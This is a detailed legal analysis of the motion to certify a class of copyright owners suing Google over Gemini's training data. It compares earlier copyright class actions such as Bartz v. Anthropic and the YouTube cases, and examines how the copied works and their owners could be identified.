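Google is right that the class definition changed a great deal between April and October, but its claim that the plaintiffs broadened the class is only partly true. The definition in the October motion adds beneficial owners, people based abroad, and books that Google downloaded but may never have used for training. But it also names particular models and drops all unregistered works, music, video and software, so it excludes most of the people in the April class.

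Google has a better argument about timing. In its July 2026 filing, it said that the period for gathering facts was days from closing when the publishers tried to join the case in January. Google therefore had roughly three months after the October motion to investigate new issues, such as when owners had registered their works and who earned royalties from them. That is enough time for some of the work, but a lawyer preparing a defence would reasonably want to know the class definition before taking most of the evidence.

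The plaintiffs kept the newer wording in their December 2025 reply, which sought a class of owners whose works Google had downloaded to develop the same six models "or their descendants", according to MLex's *US copyright plaintiffs reply to support of class certification against Google* (2025). No news outlet appears to have described what they filed in February, after Judge Lee told them to state their exact definitions.

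The class definition was still unsettled at the hearing on 20 February, when Judge Lee said, "I need to know what you are asking me to certify." According to Courthouse News Service, Lesley Weaver replied for the plaintiffs that the class would be copyright owners who had "knowingly or unknowingly" uploaded work to Google. The October text never mentions uploading. Her answer also fits poorly with the Pirated Books Subclass, since the owners of those books did not put them on pirate sites. The reporter may have condensed a longer answer, but the exchange shows why the judge wanted a fixed text. She also questioned whether it would be practical, or even possible, to sort the claims of thousands of writers and artists into different classes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026).

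On the sanctions motion, Weaver said that in thirty years of practice she had never had to meet the other side before defining a class. This was a weak answer because Google's complaint was about Judge Lee's own standing order, not lawyers' usual practice. The judge said she was "troubled" by the failure to confer and that believing a meeting would be futile did not excuse ignoring an order.

In July, Google wrote that "nothing had changed in this case" when the publishers filed their New York suit that month. As of 5 December 2026, no ruling on sanctions against the plaintiffs had been reported, including in the posts on the case at Chat GPT Is Eating the World. Judge Lee has very probably not granted Google's request to strike the class allegations as a sanction, because that would have left nothing to certify, and both sides still treated certification as undecided in October.

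She could also choose a milder penalty, by making the plaintiffs' lawyers pay the costs their late change caused or holding them to the wording she approved in April 2025. Holding them to that wording could hurt them almost as much as losing the class allegations, because they would have to seek certification for a class that has no registration requirement and covers every kind of copyrighted work Google used.

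## How have courts ruled on earlier copyright class actions?

American courts have usually refused to let copyright owners sue as a class. White & Case's *The Sleeping Bear of AI Litigation Is Starting to Wake Up* (2025) counts about ten attempts in intellectual property cases since 2003. Almost all failed, because each owner's claim raised its own questions about ownership, validity and similarity. But the plaintiffs suing Google have one strong recent precedent in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, where Judge Alsup certified a class of book copyright owners in July 2025.

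The legal scholars Nguyen and Porter, who support class actions against AI companies, found a pattern in the older cases. Judges who focused mainly on the defendant's conduct tended to certify a class, while those who focused on the separate copyrights and defences tended to refuse. Either approach could apply to the case against Google, which put a huge number of works through the same process but took them from owners with different contracts and licences.

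Judge Lee does not have to follow any of the decisions below. Nearly all come from trial courts, which do not bind one another. The one appeal ruling comes from the Second Circuit, which covers New York and has no authority over California.

### Napster and Google Books

In *In re Napster* (2005), music publishers and songwriters sued Bertelsmann, a German media company that had lent Napster money, over the songs Napster's users had swapped. Judge Marilyn Patel, of the same district as Judge Lee, certified a class. She accepted that someone would eventually have to check ownership, registration and actual losses work by work. But every claim rested on the same uploading and downloading and raised the same questions about Bertelsmann's part in it, and she saw no sense in arguing those questions again in thousands of separate suits.

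*Napster* helps the plaintiffs with predominance, because Judge Patel did not treat the need to check each work as a reason to deny class certification. But six years later, in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court made commonality harder to show, and judges have since examined proposed classes more strictly.

The facts of *Authors Guild v. Google* are closer to those of the Gemini case, since Google was the defendant and had done the copying itself. It had scanned millions of library books without the authors' permission so that people could search them and see short extracts. In May 2012 Judge Denny Chin certified a class of US authors and their heirs. He thought that registrations and publishing contracts could show who owned the copyright in each book, and that he could handle differences between kinds of book by sorting the books into groups.

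Google appealed the class certification, arguing that many authors benefited from the scanning and would not want the suit to succeed. In July 2013 the Second Circuit said this argument might have some force but did not decide it. The court vacated the certification because a ruling on fair use might settle the whole dispute, and told Judge Chin to consider fair use first. He ruled for Google four months later, and the Second Circuit upheld his ruling in 2015.

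Google can cite the case on the order in which Judge Lee should decide the issues. The case helps Google much less on ownership or identification, because the Second Circuit found no fault with Judge Chin's reasoning on either.

### What Judge Alsup certified in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Three writers sued Anthropic in August 2024, and that December they added two companies that held rights to their books as plaintiffs. By the time Judge Alsup considered a class, he had already ruled that training on books was fair use but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not, as JURIST reported. The class claim was therefore about the downloads. His reasons are in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), which covers four groups of books:

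| Collection | What Anthropic obtained | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Books3 | 196,640 pirated files, early 2021 | Refused |
| LibGen | About five million pirated files, June 2021 | Certified |
| PiLiMi, a copy of Z-Library | At least two million more pirated files, July 2022 | Certified |
| Scanned books | Print copies that Anthropic bought and scanned from 2024 | Refused |

The catalogues that Anthropic downloaded along with LibGen and PiLiMi explain most of the difference. Each row of the LibGen catalogue listed one book's title, author, edition, publisher, year and ISBN. It also included a hash, a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Identical files produce the same code, so anyone could run the same software on a file from Anthropic's computers and check whether it was the one in the catalogue.

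Anthropic objected that the catalogues contained mistakes. Its expert, Mohit Iyyer, had found 13,733 complaints from LibGen's users over several years, about one for every 400 books. Judge Alsup took this to suggest an error rate below one per cent. When asked whether the true rate was higher, Iyyer declined to estimate it, and Alsup held that against Anthropic, which had all the files.

The plaintiffs' expert, Ben Zhao, offered a second method for doubtful cases. His software takes the text of a known book, drops every sentence shorter than ten words and computes a hash for each of the rest. It then looks for the same hashes in an unknown file. If the matches are spread through the whole file, the two books are probably the same, but if they are bunched together, the unknown book may only be quoting the known one, and a person can check. Zhao used this method to find the named plaintiffs'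 books, and Iyyer could not point to any false matches.

The plaintiffs proposed identifying each book's copyright owner by using the ISBN to look up the registration. The class covered only books that had an ISBN or an ASIN, Amazon's equivalent, and whose copyright the owner had registered within set time limits.

The plaintiffs in the Google case copied those five-year and three-month limits almost word for word. They left out an "and" that appears in Judge Alsup's version, and his wording supports the natural reading of their definition. They also changed the relevant event from downloading to training. That may hurt their case, because a download happens once on a known date, while a company may train on the same file many times.

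Judge Alsup dealt with competing owners through the claims process. Anyone who wanted money would have to swear that they owned the right to copy the book or received royalties from it, and notify everyone else with an interest. No payment could follow for 70 days. If two people claimed the same book, a judge or jury would decide between them. Anthropic would pay only once per work, regardless of the number of owners or copies. Alsup expected very few disputes because authors and publishers do business together. He based that prediction on fifty years of experience rather than evidence in the case, which makes it one of the easier parts of the order for Google to attack.

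Google could also cite the difficulty of establishing who owned the rights to the named plaintiffs' books. Andrea Bartz and Kirk Wallace Johnson had transferred their rights to companies they owned or part-owned, and Judge Alsup held that they could no longer represent the class themselves. He let the companies represent it instead and took this as proof that such ownership problems are easy to fix. But he needed several pages on contracts, film options and transfers to settle who owned the rights to three writers' books.

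### Why he refused the other two classes

Books3 came without a catalogue. Often the only clue to a book's identity was its file name, and some file names were useless. The file for *Mathematics, Substance and Surmise*, for example, was called "math". Even a correct title and author might not identify the edition, and different editions can be separate copyrighted works. Some 1,284 files had no text, and about 3,750 more had only part of a book.

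Each weakness made the other worse, because either good text or a good label can help identify a book when the other is faulty. Judge Alsup thought there might be a faster way to identify the books, but the plaintiffs had not found one despite having plenty of time. He refused to certify the class even though nobody disputed that Anthropic had downloaded the files.

He refused to certify the scanned books class mainly because his fair use ruling had removed most of the claim. The plaintiffs had some evidence that Anthropic copied scanned books for other purposes, but it was not specific or uniform enough to justify a class.

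Anthropic also warned of ruinous damages, which would have reached $750 billion at the maximum of $150,000 for each of five million books. Judge Alsup replied that *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010), a Ninth Circuit decision, bars judges from refusing to certify a class because the defendant might owe an enormous sum. *Bateman* does bind Judge Lee, so Google is unlikely to succeed with the same argument.

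After certifying a damages class, Judge Alsup did not consider an injunction class or a class limited to particular issues, both of which the plaintiffs suing Google want from Judge Lee. He also made certification conditional on receiving a complete list of works by 1 September 2025. The parties agreed to settle in August, while Anthropic's request for an appeal was pending at the Ninth Circuit, so no higher court has reviewed his reasoning.

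### The $1.5 billion settlement

The final list had 482,460 works, about 7 per cent of the seven million files. Duplicates, missing ISBNs and the registration limits probably account for most of the drop. If the same limits had a similar effect in the Google case, a class drawn from "millions" of copied books could cover far fewer works than that.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had dismissed Leovy's complaint against Google in 2024, took over *Bartz* and approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. In return, class members gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, including copying for training. They kept any claims over the output of Anthropic's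 models and over anything the company did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million in fees. Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded them about $101.5 million, or 6.8 per cent of the fund, and withheld a tenth of that until they account for the payments, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. The writer Courtney Milan calculated that this would leave $3,127 for each claimed work after all costs, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

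The settlement is good evidence that a court can find the owners of a very large number of books. The administrator combined Copyright Office records with commercial ISBN data, Amazon listings and contact details from more than 170 publishers. For 99.5 per cent of the works, it sent potential owners notices that were not returned as undeliverable. By April 2026 owners had claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3 per cent, and had submitted only 350 valid requests to leave the class, covering 1,802 works.

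Certification for a settlement is weaker evidence of what would happen in a contested case, because there will be no trial and the judge does not have to ask whether one would be manageable. The settlement also answered the hardest ownership question. Authors and publishers could accept a default split of the money, except for educational works, where their contracts govern. A court-appointed official decides any remaining disputes, without appeal.

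About 100 authors and publishers who had left the class filed their own linked suits, Writer Beware reported. Law firms outside the lead team brought two appeals over fees in August 2026. On 31 August, a class member filed another appeal, complaining among other things that the settlement left out unregistered books. That appeal could delay the payments.

### The YouTube cases and other refusals

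Google's best precedents come from suits against YouTube, which it owns. In *Football Association Premier League v. YouTube* (2013), the English football league and several music publishers tried to represent copyright owners worldwide whose work had appeared on the site without permission. Judge Louis Stanton, in New York, refused to let them and called the case a "Frankenstein monster posing as a class action".

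Users had uploaded the videos, so YouTube's liability depended partly on whether it knew about each one. The judge would have had to decide for each clip who owned the work, whether the owner had notified YouTube and whether the clip was fair use, because the answers for a football match would not have resolved a claim about a song.

Judge James Donato reached the same result ten years later in *Schneider v. YouTube* (2023). Maria Schneider, a jazz composer, and other copyright owners complained that YouTube reserved its best tool for detecting copied material for large companies and left everyone else to search for pirated uploads by hand. Judge Donato agreed with Judge Stanton that copyright claims are generally poorly suited to class actions, since each depends on its own facts and defences. Licences were one obstacle, because musicians often grant them through publishers and agents. YouTube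 argued that it had a licence to Schneider's music from her own publisher. The plaintiffs dropped the case the month after the ruling, just before trial.

*Schneider* is more useful to Google than *Premier League* because Judge Donato sits in the same district as Judge Lee, ruled long after *Wal-Mart*, and had to consider a licence defence.

Differences between class members' contracts have defeated class certification even where the defendant treated everyone alike. In *Wu v. Pearson Education*, owners of material in Pearson's textbooks said the company had printed more copies than it had paid for. One judge certified the class, but another took over the case and decertified it, partly because of "layers of individually negotiated contractual arrangements" (quoted by Nguyen and Porter). The judges' disagreement also shows how much discretion Judge Lee has over certification.

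In early 2023, a New York court refused to certify a class of musicians who wanted to reclaim the rights to their recordings from record labels, according to Inside Class Actions' *New York Court Denies Class Certification in Copyright Infringement Action* (2023). The labels replied that the recordings were "works made for hire" and had belonged to them from the start. Both sides used the same legal arguments for every recording, but the court still needed to examine how each recording came about. The comparison with the Google case is limited because ownership was the musicians' central dispute, while for most authors suing Google it is a preliminary matter.

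### Two recent cases against Meta

Eleven days before she approved the Anthropic settlement, Judge Martínez-Olguín leaned towards refusing to certify a class of artists who are suing Meta, the owner of Facebook. Jennifer Cook, who makes sculptures of snakes, says counterfeiters used photographs from her website in Facebook advertisements for fakes, according to MediaPost's *Meta Sued Over Ads For Knock-Offs*. In her complaint, *Cook v. Meta Platforms Inc* (2022), she alleged that she had reported 65 pages and accounts and hundreds of advertisements in four months of 2021, and that the accounts were still active in April 2022.

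Like the YouTube suits, *Cook* is about material that other people put on the defendant's service, in this case advertisements on Meta's. At the hearing on class certification on 9 July 2026, the judge said, "My tentative view of this is to deny plaintiffs' motion." The Daily Journal's *Meta poised to defeat class certification in copyright suit* (2026) reported that she doubted that the shared questions outweighed the separate ones about each advertisement. Law360's *Meta Nears Beating Cert. Bid By Artist Suing Over IP In Ads* adds that she was concerned about commonality and typicality. She said she still had questions, and no report of her final decision has surfaced, so Google can make only modest use of her remarks.

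In *Kadrey v. Meta*, an AI training case, the proposed class has fared badly even though the court has not ruled on certification. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided in June 2025 that Meta's training on the named authors' books was fair use on the evidence they had presented. Because he had not certified a class, his ruling bound only the thirteen named authors. Almost three years after the suit began, his *Order Granting Motion for Leave to File Fourth Amended Complaint* allowed them to add a new claim but not to gather evidence for a class.

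In both *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the judge ruled on fair use before deciding whether to certify a class, the order the Second Circuit had preferred in the Google Books case. In the Gemini case, the certification motion has come before Judge Lee first.

### How the Google motion compares

| Case | Result | List of works | Source of the copies | Proof of ownership | Licence defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
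| *Napster* (2005) | Certified | Checks left for later | Users' uploads and downloads | Work-by-work checks accepted | None comparable to Google's |
| *Authors Guild v. Google* (2012–13) | Certified, then vacated | Google's record of its scans | Library books | Registrations and contracts | None for the library scans |
| *Premier League v. YouTube* (2013) | Refused | None covering the whole class | Users' uploads | Separate inquiry for each work | Separate inquiry for each use |
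| *Schneider v. YouTube* (2023) | Refused | None covering the whole class | Users' uploads | Separate inquiry for each work | Important, and different for each owner |
| *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025) | Certified for LibGen and PiLiMi | Catalogues with ISBNs and hashes | Two pirate libraries | Registrations and sworn claims | None |
| Google motion | Undecided | No complete public list | Websites, pirate sites and other sources | Registrations, for legal and beneficial owners | Central to Google's case |

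The plaintiffs' best answer to the YouTube and Facebook cases is that Google made these copies itself, so Judge Lee would not have to ask whether it knew about a particular upload or acted on a complaint. The case is much closer to *Bartz* because the claims all concern one company's work on a small number of models. The plaintiffs are also in a fairly good position on book ownership, because their registration limits follow the *Bartz* definition and the *Bartz* settlement has shown that administrators can trace most owners of such books.

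They have no such model for images. Judge Alsup relied on ISBNs to identify books and find their registrations, but photographs don't have ISBNs. An image class would need another way to match a file in Google's data to a registration certificate and then to an owner.

The lack of an existing list of works helps Google even where the works are books. Anthropic had downloaded catalogues describing the books it took, whereas a dataset such as C4 consists of text from web pages. If Google's records are more like the Books3 filenames than the LibGen catalogue, Judge Lee could follow *Bartz* and still refuse to certify the class. The Pirated Books Subclass has the best chance of avoiding this, since its books come from the same kind of source as those in the class Judge Alsup certified. But a pirate site's web address shows where a file came from and may not identify the book or edition it contains.

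The other large difference is licences, and *Bartz* gives the plaintiffs almost no help there. Anthropic had argued that negotiating individual deals with the authors was impossible, and it did not claim to have their permission. Google says many owners agreed to its terms when they uploaded their work. Judge Lee therefore has to consider a defence that was not before Judge Alsup and that counted against the class in *Schneider*.

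## Can anyone identify the works Google copied?

Google says it kept no list of the individual books and pictures it used to train Gemini, so the plaintiffs have to find those works in the training data. Their experts have searched samples of the data and say they can match what they find to ISBNs, web addresses and Copyright Office records. The method may well work for many books, but the public version of the motion blacks out almost all the results. The plaintiffs don't have to name every class member before Judge Lee certifies a class, but they do need to persuade her that the court could determine whose works Google used.

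### Where the copies arise

David Doermann, the plaintiffs' technical expert, used Google's internal documents to describe the five stages of its work. In the *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification*, the plaintiffs rely on his report to argue that every book and picture went through the same series of steps, so one account of the process would serve for the whole class. They black out their main example of the copying, but a developer generally makes copies at each stage:

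- Acquiring the data: a crawler saves web pages, or engineers transfer files from somewhere else. Saving a book on the company's computers makes the first copy.
- Processing: engineers extract the text, filter out junk and duplicates, and convert the rest into a form the model can read. Each new version of the dataset contains another copy of every work that remains.
- Pretraining: computers load the data into memory a batch at a time, and do so again on every pass through the dataset.
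- Evaluation: engineers test the model, sometimes by training versions with and without a particular dataset to see what difference it makes. A company can therefore copy a book for a test and never use it in a finished model.
- Fine-tuning: engineers train the model further on a smaller set of examples, which may also include copyrighted works.

Processing can also strip out the information that identifies a work. Four of the web datasets that Google gave the plaintiffs' experts in 2025 had no web addresses showing where the text came from. Google's engineers found earlier versions of three of them that included the addresses, but not of the fourth, according to a court filing of 16 September by Google (2025). The Pirated Books Subclass depends on those addresses, so for the fourth dataset the plaintiffs would need another way to tell which books came from pirate sites.

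If Judge Lee accepts Doermann's account, it is good common proof of how Google copied works. It does not show which works Google copied.

### How the plaintiffs look for a work

A team led by Meredith McCarron, another of the plaintiffs' experts, took on that job. The team examined 19 datasets containing about 1.5 petabytes (1.5 million gigabytes) of data. The plaintiffs call these samples "highly curated" and complain that Google would not agree to produce more. Google says the plaintiffs chose them. It says they asked for 23 datasets, and it left out four that had no link to any of the models at issue.

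The public version of the motion lists three kinds of identifying information: ISBNs, the web addresses Google's copies came from, and Copyright Office records. The plaintiffs blacked out their description of how the team searched the data itself.

Google is not disputing at this stage that its data includes the named plaintiffs' works. Those works were easier to find than other people's would be, because the experts knew what to look for and could get copies to compare. To find a novel by someone else, they would need either its text or a dataset that included its title or ISBN. The Copyright Office's online catalogue lists titles and claimants for pictures but does not show the images, so someone would have to obtain each image before searching for it.

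The blacked-out passages make it hard to tell how far the team got. Judge Lee has the full text. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported that she let both sides file their briefs and exhibits provisionally under seal and argue later about what should stay secret.

| What the plaintiffs say | What the public can check |
|---|---|
| The sample data contains the named plaintiffs' works | Google does not dispute this for certification |
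| The experts have already found enough other works for a class | The plaintiffs black out the number |
| Google's data includes books from shadow libraries | They cite McCarron's report and a response from Google, but black out the findings |
| Google's records are better than the Books3 file names that defeated part of the class in *Bartz* | They black out the explanation, though Google confirms that most of its web datasets include web addresses |
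| Google began developing a relevant internal tool in late 2022 | They black out what it does and say Google refused to give details |

### What the record shows about shadow libraries

The plaintiffs say that Google used "pirated material, at massive scale". They also explain that shadow libraries get their books from users' uploads, scans of printed copies, and publishers' databases opened with stolen passwords. But their description of what their experts found in Google's data is redacted.

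Their sources there include Google's amended response to a request for admission, a statement that one side asks the other to admit or deny in writing. An admission by Google would be powerful evidence, but the public version does not show whether Google made one.

The authors and the two publishers who tried to join them alleged that Common Crawl picked up pirated books while collecting web pages and that Google then used the archive. *The shadowy allegations v. Google asserted by book authors, now publishers* (2026), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, pointed out that neither group appeared to allege that Google had downloaded files straight from LibGen. In its formal answer, Google admitted creating C4 and Infiniset but said it lacked the knowledge to respond to the allegation about pirated books in Common Crawl, which is a standard legal response that counts as a denial.

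The blog also suggested, in what its author called a hunch, that Google had a reason to avoid pirate libraries because it had already scanned 40 million printed books for Google Books. This is a sensible reason to doubt that Google downloaded pirated books deliberately, but it doesn't rule out pirated text in Common Crawl, since a crawler can collect such text without anyone at Google choosing it. The *Washington Post*'s discovery of a Z-Library address in C4 is still the best public evidence that this happened.

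The motion may go further than the complaints. In a joint statement to the court dated 3 October 2025, available through Law360, the plaintiffs said that a Google witness, Li Xiao, had admitted that Google "targeted" a type of material they called "core class works". The plaintiffs redacted the description of this material, which could equally be pirated books or something Google obtained lawfully.

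Pirated books in a web crawl would be scattered among billions of ordinary pages and might be incomplete. The authors suing Anthropic could use the pirate libraries' own catalogues to list the books. The plaintiffs suing Google may have more trouble listing them, even if they prove that Google used pirated books.

The plaintiffs say Google had three main sources of high-quality material, but they black out all three. Questions at the February 2026 hearing about work uploaded to Google suggest that one source was Google's own services. This raises the separate issue of whether Google already had permission to use that work.

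### A list or a recipe

At that hearing, Google's lawyer David Kramer asked, "How do we know what works are covered?" According to Courthouse News Service, he said Google did not keep lists of the individual works it used to train Gemini. The plaintiffs' lawyer Lesley Weaver replied that this "doesn't make sense", because Google was trying to make "a better cake" and was "keeping track of what is in the recipe".

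Both lawyers could be right. Google has "data cards", documents that describe the datasets used for its models, and the plaintiffs picked their samples from them. The cards are a kind of recipe, but a card can list a collection of web pages without listing any book in it.

The lack of a list would matter much less if Google could search its data for a particular book, and the plaintiffs appear to argue that it can. They write that Google's internal teams "can and do" perform a task, which they redacted, and add, "So too can Google here." Google's September filing partly supports them, because it says the web datasets contained hundreds of millions of pairs of text and web addresses. Someone could use those pairs to build an index of web pages, though turning that index into a list of registered books would take several more steps.

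Kramer's question also fits awkwardly with Google's position five months earlier. In September 2025, while opposing the plaintiffs' request for more time with the data, Google argued that they had no need to "catalog every work" and could instead use a sample to argue that identifying the works later was feasible. It said a full inventory, if it ever mattered, would belong to the later stage when the court decides whether Google infringed. Google can still argue that McCarron's sample fails to show a workable method, but its earlier position weakens any objection that the plaintiffs have no complete list.

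The plaintiffs have also changed their position. In September they told the court that complete training data was "indispensable" to certification, but a month later they relied on samples when they asked it to certify a class.

### The fight over the data

By 1 May 2025, three months before the original deadline for the certification motion, the plaintiffs had seen no training data. In the *Joint Mid-Discovery Case Management Statement* (2025), they complained that Google had handed over only 1,939 documents, about half of them already public, and no emails. Google replied that the plaintiffs were asking for far too much, including searches of 62 employees' files. It also said about half of the plaintiffs' own documents were junk, including more than 400 emails from the Michaels chain of craft stores.

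Google offered sample datasets and agreed facts that would spare the plaintiffs from proving everything from the data. The two sides agreed to this approach later that month, and the plaintiffs' experts got access to the data around the start of July. On 5 August, three days before the motion was due, Judge Lee ruled on their request for another three months.

The judge criticised both sides in her *Order Amending Case Schedule* (2025), the plaintiffs more harshly. She wrote that they had "wasted time on distractions", including the fail-safe class definition and overbroad demands for evidence. She noted that they had had eight months to prepare, while the authors suing Anthropic had filed their motion less than six months after their first case conference. She called Google "somewhat intransigent" and suggested this might stem from its belief that no class would ever be certified. She found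 the training data "plausibly relevant" to certification and gave the plaintiffs 45 days.

In September they asked for six more weeks, partly because of a mistake by Google. Some of its data was stored as records with two parts, a "key" that labels the record and a "value" that normally holds the content. To make the files easier to use, a Google engineer converted them to another format and copied only the values. In a dataset called GCC, the web addresses were in the keys, so the addresses were missing from the converted files.

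Google said the mistake affected about 3 per cent of the data and that the plaintiffs could still read the addresses in the original files. It had restored the addresses by 30 August. Susan van Keulen, the magistrate judge handling evidence disputes, had little sympathy for the plaintiffs' technical complaints and refused most of their requests. Judge Lee then granted a three-week extension, which Google had offered as a compromise, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee grants 3 weeks extension to scheduling order for class certification* (2025).

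Google's main argument in September was that none of this mattered much to certification, because even with a perfect list of works the court would still have to examine each work's ownership, registration and licences. That is a fair point, but the list is still relevant because a court has to know that Google used a book before anyone needs to ask who owns it.

The October statement to the court was about datasets the plaintiffs had not yet seen. They wanted Common Crawl and three versions of FineWeb, a collection of cleaned-up web text drawn from Common Crawl. They also wanted to know whether Google had used The Pile, which included Books3, or two versions of another public collection, RedPajama. According to the plaintiffs, Xiao testified that a Google data team had acquired the FineWeb and Common Crawl data and made it available to Google DeepMind.

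Google answered that it had never trained any of the models at issue on these seven datasets. It said that making data available is not the same as using it, and that Xiao did not work at DeepMind and had denied knowing what data DeepMind used. Google also pointed to an internal proposal to use most of these datasets in future, which stated that Google had not yet done so. Google said nobody had approved the proposal.

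Google made C4 from Common Crawl and used C4 to train LaMDA, so its denial about Common Crawl presumably meant that it had not trained on the raw archive.

Google did acknowledge using an eighth dataset, whose name is redacted in the filing, to train versions 2 and 3 of Gemini. It said the plaintiffs could have asked for this one months earlier. It called the dataset "one of many" used for those versions, so a full search would probably have to cover more than the 19 samples.

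The plaintiffs argued that downloading alone brings a work into the case. If so, they need to search everything Google collected, including data it rejected. Google relied on *Nazemian v. Nvidia*, a similar suit involving some of the same lawyers. Judge Jon Tigar upheld an order in that case limiting the evidence to the one dataset the authors had plausibly alleged Nvidia used. No report of Judge van Keulen's decision on the Google datasets has appeared.

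In October the parties gave 13 February 2026 as the last day for gathering facts. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported on 19 February that discovery had been stayed. If the 13 February date still held, the stay mainly postponed the experts' reports and any unfinished disputes. Weaver told the judge at the hearing that the plaintiffs wanted more evidence from Google to identify the training sets, but the stay means that for now they have to win certification with the samples they already have.

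### What the law requires

The Ninth Circuit does not require plaintiffs to show separately that class members would be easy to identify. It settled the point in *Briseno v. ConAgra Foods* (2017), a case about Wesson cooking oil labelled "100% Natural". ConAgra argued that shoppers don't keep receipts for cooking oil, so nobody could reliably tell who had bought it. The court refused to deny class certification for that reason alone.

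The plaintiffs cite a later Ninth Circuit case, *True Health Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2018), for the same rule. They add that objective records, such as copyright registrations, will identify class members.

Google accepts that there is no separate test. In a filing of 6 January, Google (2026) argued that under *Briseno* a judge should still consider practical difficulties when applying the conditions written into Rule 23, especially superiority. That reading is sound, because a judge who thinks a trial would require thousands of searches can find that a class action is not the better way to resolve the dispute. Judge Alsup was also bound by *Briseno* and still refused to certify the Books3 class.

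The Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, is stricter. Plaintiffs who seek a damages class there must show a "reliable and administratively feasible" way to identify its members. Google benefited from that rule on 27 August 2026, when Judge Joshua Wolson refused to certify a class in *In re Google Inc. Cookie Placement Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a case in the US District Court for the District of Delaware.

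The plaintiffs in that case said Google bypassed the privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser in 2011 and 2012 to place advertising cookies, which help track what people do online. But Safari users could also have received the same cookies in other ways, and no surviving record showed who had received one through the alleged workaround. The plaintiffs conceded that they could not identify the class. They blamed Google for losing the encryption keys to some of its old logs, but Judge Wolson found that Google had no duty to keep the keys, and the plaintiffs' expert could not say that the keys would have solved the problem.

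The Third Circuit's stricter rule does not apply in California. But Judge Wolson also held that the plaintiffs failed on predominance, a ground Google can raise in any federal court. He reasoned that even if they proved everything about Google's conduct, a jury would still have to decide user by user whether it had affected each person. Google can make the same argument about authors, because proof that it trained on books does not show that it trained on a particular author's book.

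The evidence in the two cases differs. There may never have been a record of which Safari users received the cookies through the workaround, but Google still has at least 19 of its training datasets, and anyone with access can search them for a passage from a novel. The plaintiffs' expert in Delaware could only say that a method might exist if he had more data, while McCarron's team has tried one on real data. Judge Lee can read the results, though the public cannot.

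If those results persuade her, she could do as Judge Alsup did and certify a class on condition that the plaintiffs produce a complete list of works. Alsup gave the plaintiffs in his case about six weeks. That would be far too short here, since Google says it spent many hundreds of engineering hours preparing the 19 samples, and a single search by the plaintiffs' experts could take 23 hours.

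## Can ownership be proved for the whole class at once?

Ownership can be proved only in part for the whole class at once. Copyright Office records can give the court a presumed owner for most registered books, but they don't show which authors earn royalties, and they can omit contracts that gave someone else the right to copy a book. The plaintiffs say the court can deal with those details after it answers the questions common to the whole class. Google says there are too many such details and cites the named plaintiffs' own works as evidence.

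### Why one book can have several owners

Copyright is a set of separate rights, such as the rights to copy, translate or film a book, and an owner can transfer each to a different person. Charles Graeber, one of the authors who sued Anthropic, gave a publisher the exclusive right to reproduce *The Good Nurse* in English in return for royalties. Film companies bought options on the book, and Graeber's own company licensed Czech and Italian translations, according to the certification order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Judge Alsup held that Graeber could still represent the class because the case concerned only the right to make copies, and he had exchanged that right for royalties.

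The first owner of a copyright is normally the author. Co-authors of a joint work own it together, but the writer and illustrator of a picture book may each own a part. Susan K. Mitchell wrote *The Rainforest Grew All Around*, for instance, and McLennan illustrated it. Copyright usually lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so heirs may own the rights by the time anyone sues. Authors and their heirs can also take back many transferred rights after about 35 years.

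The main exception is work made for hire. An employer counts as the author of whatever an employee creates as part of the job. Freelance work can qualify too, but only if both sides sign an agreement and the work falls into one of nine categories, including translations and illustrations for someone else's book.

Section 501(b) of the Copyright Act lets the "legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right" sue over infringements that happened while they owned it. A publisher with the exclusive right to print a novel is a legal owner. A novelist who gave up that right for royalties is a beneficial owner, but one who sold it for a flat fee generally is not. In *Warren v. Fox Family Worldwide* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that a composer of television music was not a beneficial owner, even though he received royalties, because he had written the music as work made for hire.

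The October 2025 class definition defines ownership more loosely than Judge Alsup's did. He limited his class to owners of the right to reproduce a book, while the plaintiffs suing Google include all legal or beneficial owners of "registered copyrights" and don't specify which right. A film company that owns only the film rights could claim to belong to the class. The definition also doesn't say when a member must have owned the copyright, so it could include a publisher that bought the rights after Google's training and has no claim over the earlier copying. Judge Lee could fix both problems by rewording the definition.

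### What a registration certificate proves

The presumption that a timely certificate is accurate covers only the facts on it. The certificate names the author and the "claimant", who held title to the whole copyright at registration. A publishing contract may not appear on it. Graeber was the claimant on the 2013 certificate for *The Good Nurse*, although a publisher had obtained the exclusive English-language right in 2007. Recording such transfers with the Copyright Office is optional. To prove that an author still earns royalties, the plaintiffs would need the contract, a royalty statement or a sworn claim.

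Google can rebut the presumption with evidence that someone else created the work, that an employer owned it, or that the author copied it from earlier material. A mistake on the form is usually not enough. Under section 411(b), a registration fails only if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led the Copyright Office to refuse it. In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law excuses an error, just as an honest mistake about the facts does. This rule saves many flawed registrations, but it makes the remaining disputes harder to resolve for a whole class because they depend on what each applicant knew.

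### One graphic novel under the proposed definition

Suppose a cartoonist writes and draws a graphic novel. It comes out with an ISBN in 2019, and the cartoonist registers the copyright a month later. The publisher has the exclusive right to print and sell the book and pays the cartoonist royalties. A freelance painter made the cover. In 2023 Google uses the whole book, including the pictures, to train Gemini without an AI licence.

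| Person | What they own | Proposed class | Payment if the class wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Legal owner of the right to copy the book | Books | A share of the award for the book |
| Cartoonist | Beneficial owner of that right | Books, and probably Images for the drawings | A share of the same award |
| Painter who kept the copyright and registered the cover in time | Legal owner of the cover | Images | Possibly a separate award |
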